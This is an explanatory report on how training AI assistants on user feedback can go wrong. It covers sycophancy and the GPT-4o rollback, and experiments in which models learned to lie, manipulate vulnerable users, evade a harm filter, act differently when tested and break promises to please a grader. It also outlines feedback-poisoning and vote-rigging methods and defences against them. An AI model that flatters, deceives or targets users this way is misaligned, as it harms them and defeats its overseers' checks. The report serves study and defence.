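Faster updates help when an assistant is still acting on people's past preferences, but not when a feedback loop amplifies what people want, as the homework helper's does. Such a loop would only reach the wrong level sooner. A company therefore needs to know which problem it has before it speeds up its rounds.

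### Harmful drift and moral change

A company can't treat every change in values as damage. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tests for AI systems, cites the abolition of slavery as moral progress that worked against lock-in. A model tied permanently to its first users' values would resist such progress. The tests include tracking values as they change, predicting those changes, and managing how values and AI affect each other.

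How a change comes about may be a better guide than its direction. When Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude, they excluded cases in which someone had thought about Claude's view and felt that the new position was authentically their own, or had revised a moral judgment after learning that they had the facts wrong.

By this standard, a student who comes to prefer hints after seeing their effect on exam results has learned something. Another student may come to prefer full solutions after losing the ability to start a problem alone. Both would give a thumbs-up to the version they now prefer, so no one can tell learning from dependence by the clicks alone. Asking people whether their new values feel authentic helps, but it may miss influence they haven't noticed.

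### Tests a provider could run

Keeping a control group on an old version helps to catch slow harms, and is probably also the best way to measure drift. After a year or more, the company could ask both groups to judge the same unlabelled answers. Suppose the homework helper had settled at level 2, while the control group's version stayed at level 0. Students in the control group would still prefer level 1, and the others would prefer level 2. Their preferences would differ by one level and their models by two, so s would be 1 / 2, or 0.5. The company should assign whole schools to each version, because classmates share answers and expectations.

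Hardt's equations also give a test that requires no control group. The agreement level rises by 1 in the first round and by 0.5 in the second, and dividing the second rise by the first also gives s = 0.5. Hardt shows that this test can mislead if users' underlying wishes or their sensitivity are changing at the same time.

The company could also run separate loops in two groups of schools, starting one with a model that favours hints and the other with a model that favours full solutions. If the loops settled in different places, the result would depend partly on the company's first choice. Even if they settled in the same place, it could be the wrong one. With s = 0.5, for example, the homework helper ends at level 2 wherever it starts.

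The company could test whether students would endorse a change by showing them the exam results and the arguments on both sides, asking them to go without the helper for a few weeks, and then repeating the comparison. A preference that survived would be better evidence of what they value than one that disappeared. But the old model has influenced the control group too, so the company would also need to survey students who had never used a chatbot for homework. Such students may soon be hard to find.

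## Models that learn to please or manipulate their users

A model trained on users' approval can earn it by helping them or by telling them what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or goes against their interests. It is a kind of reward hacking, and it is harder to catch than the farewells at Meta or the invalid tool calls at Cursor because the people it misleads are often happy with the answer. Experiments suggest that people reward sycophancy, and that training on simulated users' approval can push a small model from flattery into lying and manipulation. It is much less certain that real users' clicks would push a modern model that far.

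### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter people combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

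Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while a reward based on clicks gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the click-based reward gets 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.74.

Before the release, the new version did mostly well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. The company released the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

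OpenAI says that, besides flattering users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained within days, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

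In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in a second explanation, it blamed the combination of changes and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither explanation describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. The case is better evidence that a click-based reward can pass every check and still be part of a bad update than that such a reward caused the shift.

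Users also exposed the problem, and OpenAI acted on it in three days. But the flattery they complained about was very obvious, and many of them complained in public posts. A version that agreed with people only slightly too often might have stayed online for months.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try new versions early. Most importantly, it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test looked good.

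### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people loved the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. When the company removed it in August 2025, paying subscribers objected so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some of them needed more time to move their work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

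OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate demand, since the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Schechner (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* that one user started crying at the news. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described others who tried to build their own versions.

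By then, GPT-4o faced more serious complaints than annoying flattery. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from the model, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though these links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

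Newer models are less sycophantic. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. OpenAI consulted 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and built new tests with experts' help. The improvement seems to be due in large part to people deciding what the model should do, and there is no sign that more rounds of user feedback would have produced it.

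### People's taste for agreement

Experiments suggest that users commonly like agreement, though the affection for GPT-4o might reflect a small group of unusual users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

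In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues then had 800 Americans talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o told to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version given the opposite instructions. After eight turns, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

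In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts that Reddit users had judged, then wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply from a chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Telling people that a human had written the reply didn't change its effect on their judgment. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as fair or objective, so they may not have noticed anything to complain about.

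The study's main weakness is that it compared agreement with disapproval and didn't test a balanced reply. People may have been marking down a chatbot for telling them they were unjustified, and might have liked a kind reply that also named their mistake. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. The study also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone lost a friend.

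Even a preference this modest can matter in a feedback loop, because each round of training pushes the model in the same direction. Sycophancy may also change who gives feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If those users leave these conversations, a larger share of the remaining ratings of personal advice will come from users who enjoy the flattery.

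Evidence from real votes is more mixed than evidence from the experiments. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments to check whether the answers people preferred were more agreeable. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, since agreeing with a correct claim is accurate. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. Much of the preference for agreement across the three collections came from cases where agreeing was appropriate.

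The more worrying exceptions are in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made moral claims that the researchers' grading model judged invalid. The gap there also more than doubled, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values using annotators in five countries, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The two datasets differ in many ways, but Chatbot Arena's voters are more like the users in a feedback loop because they rate answers to their own questions.

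User feedback is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found it in models that had received no feedback training, although another researcher didn't find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. AI judges can also introduce it, so a company that replaced user feedback with an AI judge would still have to check for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, and it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than versions trained with those values played down.

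### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of repeatedly training a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version, and the researchers labelled the best-received conversations thumbs-up and the worst-received thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these labels, and repeated this until approval stopped rising. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation.

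| Conversation | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

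The original model rarely did most of these things, and the training relied on random variation in its answers for them to appear. Harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds.

In those first experiments, every simulated user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they approved when it supported a harmful wish. Everyone else rewarded sound advice. Even when the vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving well with the rest. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, so the model can use other clues.

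An example with invented figures shows why a small minority of vulnerable users is enough. Suppose sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

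Encouraging every user would sharply lower the model's score, but encouraging only the vulnerable ones raises it, so an A/B test would show that change as a small improvement.

### Why the safeguards failed

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it supplied up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which might have reassured a company that relied on them.

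The second remedy used another model as a filter to read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This behavior was harder for the filter to recognize as harmful, and it would be harder for a customer to recognize too.

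Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the tests contain few clues that would set off the harmful behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers gave the trained model a private space to think, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

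These results show what a feedback loop can produce, but not how often a real one would. The models were small, although the harm also appeared in Google's Gemma 2, which has up to 27 billion parameters. All the approval was simulated, in most settings by the same model being trained. Williams and colleagues admit that their setup for advice on risky steps was unrealistic, because the harmful step always turned out well. They didn't test on real people, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on approval taught models to mislead real human judges about facts and code. That study reasonably supports the basic mechanism, but not the most extreme behaviour.

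### When the model can't tell users apart

A later experiment suggests that a feedback loop can do harm without targeting particular users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on conversations with simulated users, using the users' emotional state at the end as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model couldn't see which ones. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts of the kind that Cheng and colleagues used. This time, half of the posters were at fault and half weren't.

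With no validation-seekers in training, the model cleared about 35% of the authors who were at fault, roughly the same as before. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points the researchers added to the share of validation-seekers. The model also cleared more of the innocent authors. It had no reliable way to identify the users who wanted reassurance, so it became more willing to reassure everyone.

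The model didn't get worse at telling the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a score from signal-detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of innocent authors cleared) − z(share of at-fault authors cleared)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The original model cleared 61% of innocent authors and 34% of guilty ones, which gives 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. A model that cleared 76% and 51% would score about the same, but it would excuse half of the guilty authors. In the experiment, discrimination held steady or rose slightly as the threshold for approval fell.

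At-fault authors gained almost no protection from adding a request to be told directly if they were wrong. The training made the model about 11 points more likely to clear them with the request, compared with 13 points without it. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again did not detect the change.

When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved much like Williams and colleagues' model. It told at least 96% of the people who sought validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and was stricter with the rest. The two studies' results are therefore consistent, because a model may learn to flatter only susceptible users if it can recognize them, and may flatter everybody a little more if it can't.

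This experiment also used a small model and simulated users. The researchers then looked at six published models that other teams had trained to be empathetic. Five of them cleared more at-fault authors who asked for honesty than the original versions did. But those models had also changed in other ways, and of the two models the researchers had predicted would show the effect, only one clearly did.

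Commercial chatbots increasingly have the information they would need to target people. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points. Personal memory can help a model remember that a student likes short answers, but this result shows that it can also make the model more likely to agree with the student's mistakes. The study tested finished models rather than training new ones, so it isn't evidence that a feedback loop had taught the models to exploit anyone.

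### Models that side with their grader

Flattery might be one example of a broader habit of doing whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

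In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

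These versions had no safety training, and the run was meant to improve their abilities, not to please users, so the result may not apply to a finished chatbot. But in a feedback loop the user does some of the grading, so a model with this habit would have a reason to be honest only where it expected honesty to earn a thumbs-up. It might also behave well when it recognized that it was being tested.

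### Ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. A customer who rates a shopping assistant before the television they bought arrives is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters see what happened before they give a rating. They simulate the outcomes because waiting for real ones is slow and can expose people to harm.

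In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer chooses between two conversations only after this step. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by making false claims. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot still can't influence the errors.

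The researchers tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who had to shop for products with particular features. They scored each decision by its true benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 for a suitable television when the cheapest cost $600 would score 0.75.

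| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. An A/B test that used only the first ratings would have shown no real difference between the two.

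Shopping suits this method because the customer's requirement is clear and the product either meets it or doesn't. It would be much harder to simulate what a student will remember in an exam after months of hints or full solutions, since the company would already need to know which teaches better. It could instead ask students to rate the helper's explanations after they get their real exam results. Those ratings would arrive too late to guide a weekly release, but the company could check its faster signals against them.

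Hindsight can also mislead. Someone who cuts off a friend on a chatbot's advice may never find out that an apology would have worked. And someone whom a system has turned into a conspiracy theorist may later be grateful for its influence, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.

OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would penalize flattery that people tire of, but not necessarily flattery they come to depend on. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot, and the people who fought to keep GPT-4o were among its most satisfied long-term users. A longer-term measure is more useful if it tracks something other than satisfaction, such as exam results or whether people made up after an argument.

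### Limits that approval can't buy off

In a weighted total, a large enough gain in approval can make up for a loss of anything else. Suppose the homework helper's score is 70% accuracy and 30% approval. A new version lowers accuracy from 90% to 86% but raises approval from 60% to 70%. Its total rises from 81.0 to 81.2, so the company would choose it. The company could instead choose the most popular version among those that are at least 90% accurate, which would rule out the new version regardless of its approval.

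A limit of this kind would be well suited to controlling sycophancy. The company could set a maximum rate at which the helper accepts students' wrong answers, and use approval to choose between versions that stay below it. The helper could still be friendly, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a warm tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. But warmth and sycophancy can be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

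The limit is only as good as the measurement behind it. Williams and colleagues used a filter as a strict limit, but their booking assistant got around it by discouraging people from travelling. A company would therefore have to keep looking for new kinds of harm and update the limit when it found them, which requires both automatic scores and people who read conversations.

### Checks that can block a release

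Standard tests missed the harm in two experiments, which suggests that companies need tests designed to detect it. Zhang and colleagues' approach is easy to copy. A company can collect conflicts in which it is already known whether the user was at fault, then measure how often the model absolves users who were at fault and users who weren't, with and without a request for honesty. It shouldn't count warmth itself as a failure, because a kind reply can still tell people that they were wrong.

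Another test is to change only the user. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a journalist who told ChatGPT, in separate conversations, that social media had made people happier and that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT answered the first claim with "I agree with part of that" and the second with "Broadly, yes". One pair of answers proves little, and the second claim may be more accurate. With thousands of pairs, a company could measure how far its model's opinions shift toward the user's. It could also have a confident student and an anxious one ask the same question, to see whether the model treats them differently.

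A random sample of conversations could easily miss vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations from different users has about a one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Reviewers would do better to look for users who seem dependent or distressed and read their conversations separately. They should also use real conversations where privacy rules allow it, since a model that adapts to its grader might behave differently when it is obviously being tested.

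Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company went with the A/B test results instead. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will reduce sycophancy on their own, because it brings users back, and they suggest that regulators require an audit of a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI has reduced sycophancy in its newer models without such a rule, although it did so after a public embarrassment and while facing lawsuits. An outside audit would matter most when users are happy with a sycophantic model and the company is under little pressure to change it.

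## Users who game the feedback

Users can game a feedback loop too, by reacting in ways that don't reflect what they think of an answer. In simulations, a few hundred dishonest reactions were enough to make small models favour false claims. Providers can make gaming harder, but most of their defences rely on distrusting unusual feedback, which honest people with unusual needs also give.

### One click, several motives

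Suppose the homework helper's logs suddenly fill with thumbs-down clicks on answers that give hints. Some may be sincere but unusual feedback from dyslexic students who find hints hard to piece together. Others may come from students who like hints but reject every one because they slightly prefer full solutions. These students are exaggerating, which is a mild form of strategic feedback. A class might also agree in a group chat to click together, which is a coordinated campaign, or a rival company might click to make the helper worse, which is sabotage.

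The company sees the same clicks whatever the users' motives, so it has to guess why they clicked. Even coordinated feedback may be honest, because parents who discover a real fault might organize a campaign to get it fixed.

Most students have little to gain from strategic feedback. One student in 1,000 can barely influence the shared model, and a student who wants full solutions can more easily ask for them and let personal memory store the preference. Sellers who want the model to recommend their products have much more to gain, as do political groups that want it to repeat their version of events, because one change to the model reaches every user.

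### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. The company advertised on Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users soon got Tay to post offensive messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

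Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that people told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added their phrases to its vocabulary. But a bot can repeat a phrase without learning anything, so it isn't clear how much users changed what Tay later told other people. The episode is good evidence that a company can underestimate hostile users, but weak evidence about the effects of training a model on their feedback.

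### False facts from a thumbs-up

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at MIT, simulated an attacker with ordinary user access, who could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't write the model's answers or edit the training data. Researchers call this feedback poisoning. The attacker's feedback made up 10% of 2,000 examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The main experiments used an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on another of about the same size.

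One attack promoted false claims about an animal that doesn't exist. Before training, the model chose the false claim over the truth in 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that relied on standard benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

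The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same amount of bad feedback, it relied on what it had known before instead of repeating the invented facts or news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were bad, it gave a false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits carried over better, appearing in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than adding a new fact. The reported effect was also much smaller with a second common training method, at 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

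More worryingly, honest feedback did little to weaken the effect of bad feedback. When the researchers mixed 100 bad examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. They think this is because the bad examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other things and don't counteract that shift. A service with millions of honest users may therefore be less safe than it seems.

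These tests used small open models and a simulated pipeline, not a live service. A real provider would probably remove near-duplicates and take only a sample of each user's feedback. If it accepted at most ten examples per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 200 bad ones. That would be a modest obstacle for someone with money at stake.

### Means, medians and false rankings

Exaggeration is harder to call an attack, and how well it works depends on how the company combines feedback. Suppose five students rate how detailed they want explanations to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the student who wants 7 answers 10.

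| | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| One student exaggerates | 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.6 | 5 |

If the company uses the mean, the exaggeration brings the result closer to what the student wants, but it doesn't move the median, the middle rating. A student can shift the median by claiming a rating on the other side of it, but this moves the median away from what they want. If the student who wants 4 claims to want 10, the median rises from 5 to 6.

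Taking the median makes honesty each student's best strategy here because the options fall along a line and each student prefers results closer to their own favourite. Many choices about a chatbot don't have this form. Ordinary preference training roughly follows a Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that people who understand this rule can gain by misreporting their preferences.

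In the earlier example of 100 students, the hint followed by the solution beat the full solution by 70% to 60%, although 60 students liked the full solution best. But if 21 of those 60 pretend to prefer the hint alone, which they like least, to the hint followed by the solution, the latter drops to 59.5% and the full solution wins with 60%.

### The price of a rule that nobody can game

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that don't involve chance and let people rank the options in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options. The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the median works on a restricted set of preferences.

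Another way to discourage gaming is to use chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a "random dictatorship" as its main example. This method draws one person at random and follows that person's wishes. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a lie would matter only if the liar were drawn, and it would then bring about something they didn't want. But a compromise that is everyone's second choice can never win.

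*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to training. One of its examples, adapted here to the homework helper, has two raters. Answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. If both are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ana instead claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported benefit from A falls to 0, A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Ana's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

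Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, however many honest raters there are. A strategyproof method, which removes any incentive to game the ratings, can't guarantee more than 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit with k raters, or 20% with five raters and 0.1% with 1,000. These figures are also worst cases, in which, for example, the one person whose view counts wants the opposite of everybody else, so they don't predict how much a typical service would lose.

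The researchers propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, such as brevity or warmth, and takes the median for each quality separately. It allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each of them supplies more comparisons. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the most the method can fall short of the best result is

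√(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

where d is the number of qualities, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. If k doubles, each rater has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same. This is a poor fit for a public chatbot, which has millions of users who each react a handful of times. The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust each quality independently, and in practice training for warmth can affect accuracy.

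### Vote rigging on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena gives some idea of how well a real voting system resists cheating. The site ranks models by the votes of users, who compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a motive to cheat. Meta's reward model uses the same ranking formula to turn annotators' choices into scores.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that hiding models' names from voters gave little protection, because simple classifiers could recognize a chosen model's answers about 95% of the time. In simulations based on real votes, moving a leading model up one place took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. An attacker would have to request about 206,000 comparisons to cast that many votes, because the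 chosen model appears only occasionally.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that uses every comparison, not just those that include the chosen model. The formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the chosen model's rank. With this approach, hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. In an idealized test, 20,000 rigged votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker targeted only comparisons that included the chosen model.

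Both teams worked on simulated copies of Chatbot Arena. When the first study came out, the site's operators knew of no real attempts to game it. They already had some defences, such as bot detection, and were adding more.

Close rankings can be fragile even if nobody cheats. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same. But when a company is choosing between two closely matched versions, a few unusual votes could decide the outcome, whether or not those votes were honest.

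### Account limits, track records and troll filters

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can do. The first leaderboard study breaks down the cost of an attack as follows:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + votes × price per vote + cost of recognizing the model

The researchers estimate that an attack would cost about $440 in total if there were no defences, nearly all of it for recognizing the model. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting votes per account means the attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of 30, for example, 3,000 votes would take 100 accounts. But people may behave differently when they can't be anonymous, and a strict limit restricts enthusiastic honest users. The researchers suggest that the limit could be set at the typical user's activity, but about half of honest users would exceed that. They also concede that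 no defence would stop a rich attacker from hiring real people to vote.

Another approach is to give more weight to users with a good track record. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose at random:

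chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a user with η = 0.5 will choose the stronger model 60% of the time. The company estimates η from each user's past choices and trains only on feedback from attentive users.

This method needs many choices from each person, because someone who clicks at random has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times in ten choices. It also catches careless users better than strategic ones. A patient attacker could build a good record on ordinary questions and lie only about the one topic that mattered to them.

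In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to catch deliberate trolls. They trained a classifier on users' labels of messages as safe or unsafe. When everyone was honest, the classifier was wrong 4% of the time. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. The best filter, which ignored users whose labels were often suspicious and then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else, reduced the error rate to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were bad and removing them all would have reduced it to 8%.

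None of the filters worked against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and between 21% and 38% with one. The filters compared users' labels with a model's predictions, and the model had no correctly labelled examples of subtle offence to learn from. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples the best filter flagged were ones it was meant to catch.

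Ju and colleagues also looked at conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to the public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. Again, considering a person's other messages helped identify the bad ones. But a nonsensical or off-topic message may come from someone who is confused or bored, so these figures don't measure how many people were trying to corrupt the bot. The researchers didn't test whether a filter's errors would build up over repeated rounds.

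### When the outlier is honest

Any defence that discounts unusual feedback can silence a minority. Suppose 90 English-speaking students rate an explanation 8 out of 10, and ten Spanish speakers rate it 1 because they can't follow it. The mean is 7.3, which is at least a small sign of a problem, but the median is 8. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings, is also 8, because the lowest tenth is the ten Spanish speakers. Ten saboteurs could have left the same ratings, so no formula that uses only the ratings can keep one group and remove the other.

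Cai and Li's method could make the same mistake. To simplify the analysis, they assume that everyone would favour the stronger model equally often. If that model is better in English but no better in Spanish, careful Spanish speakers will choose it about half the time and look careless. Cai and Li suggest that a company could estimate attentiveness separately for different groups of users, but in this case it would first have to know to group them by language.

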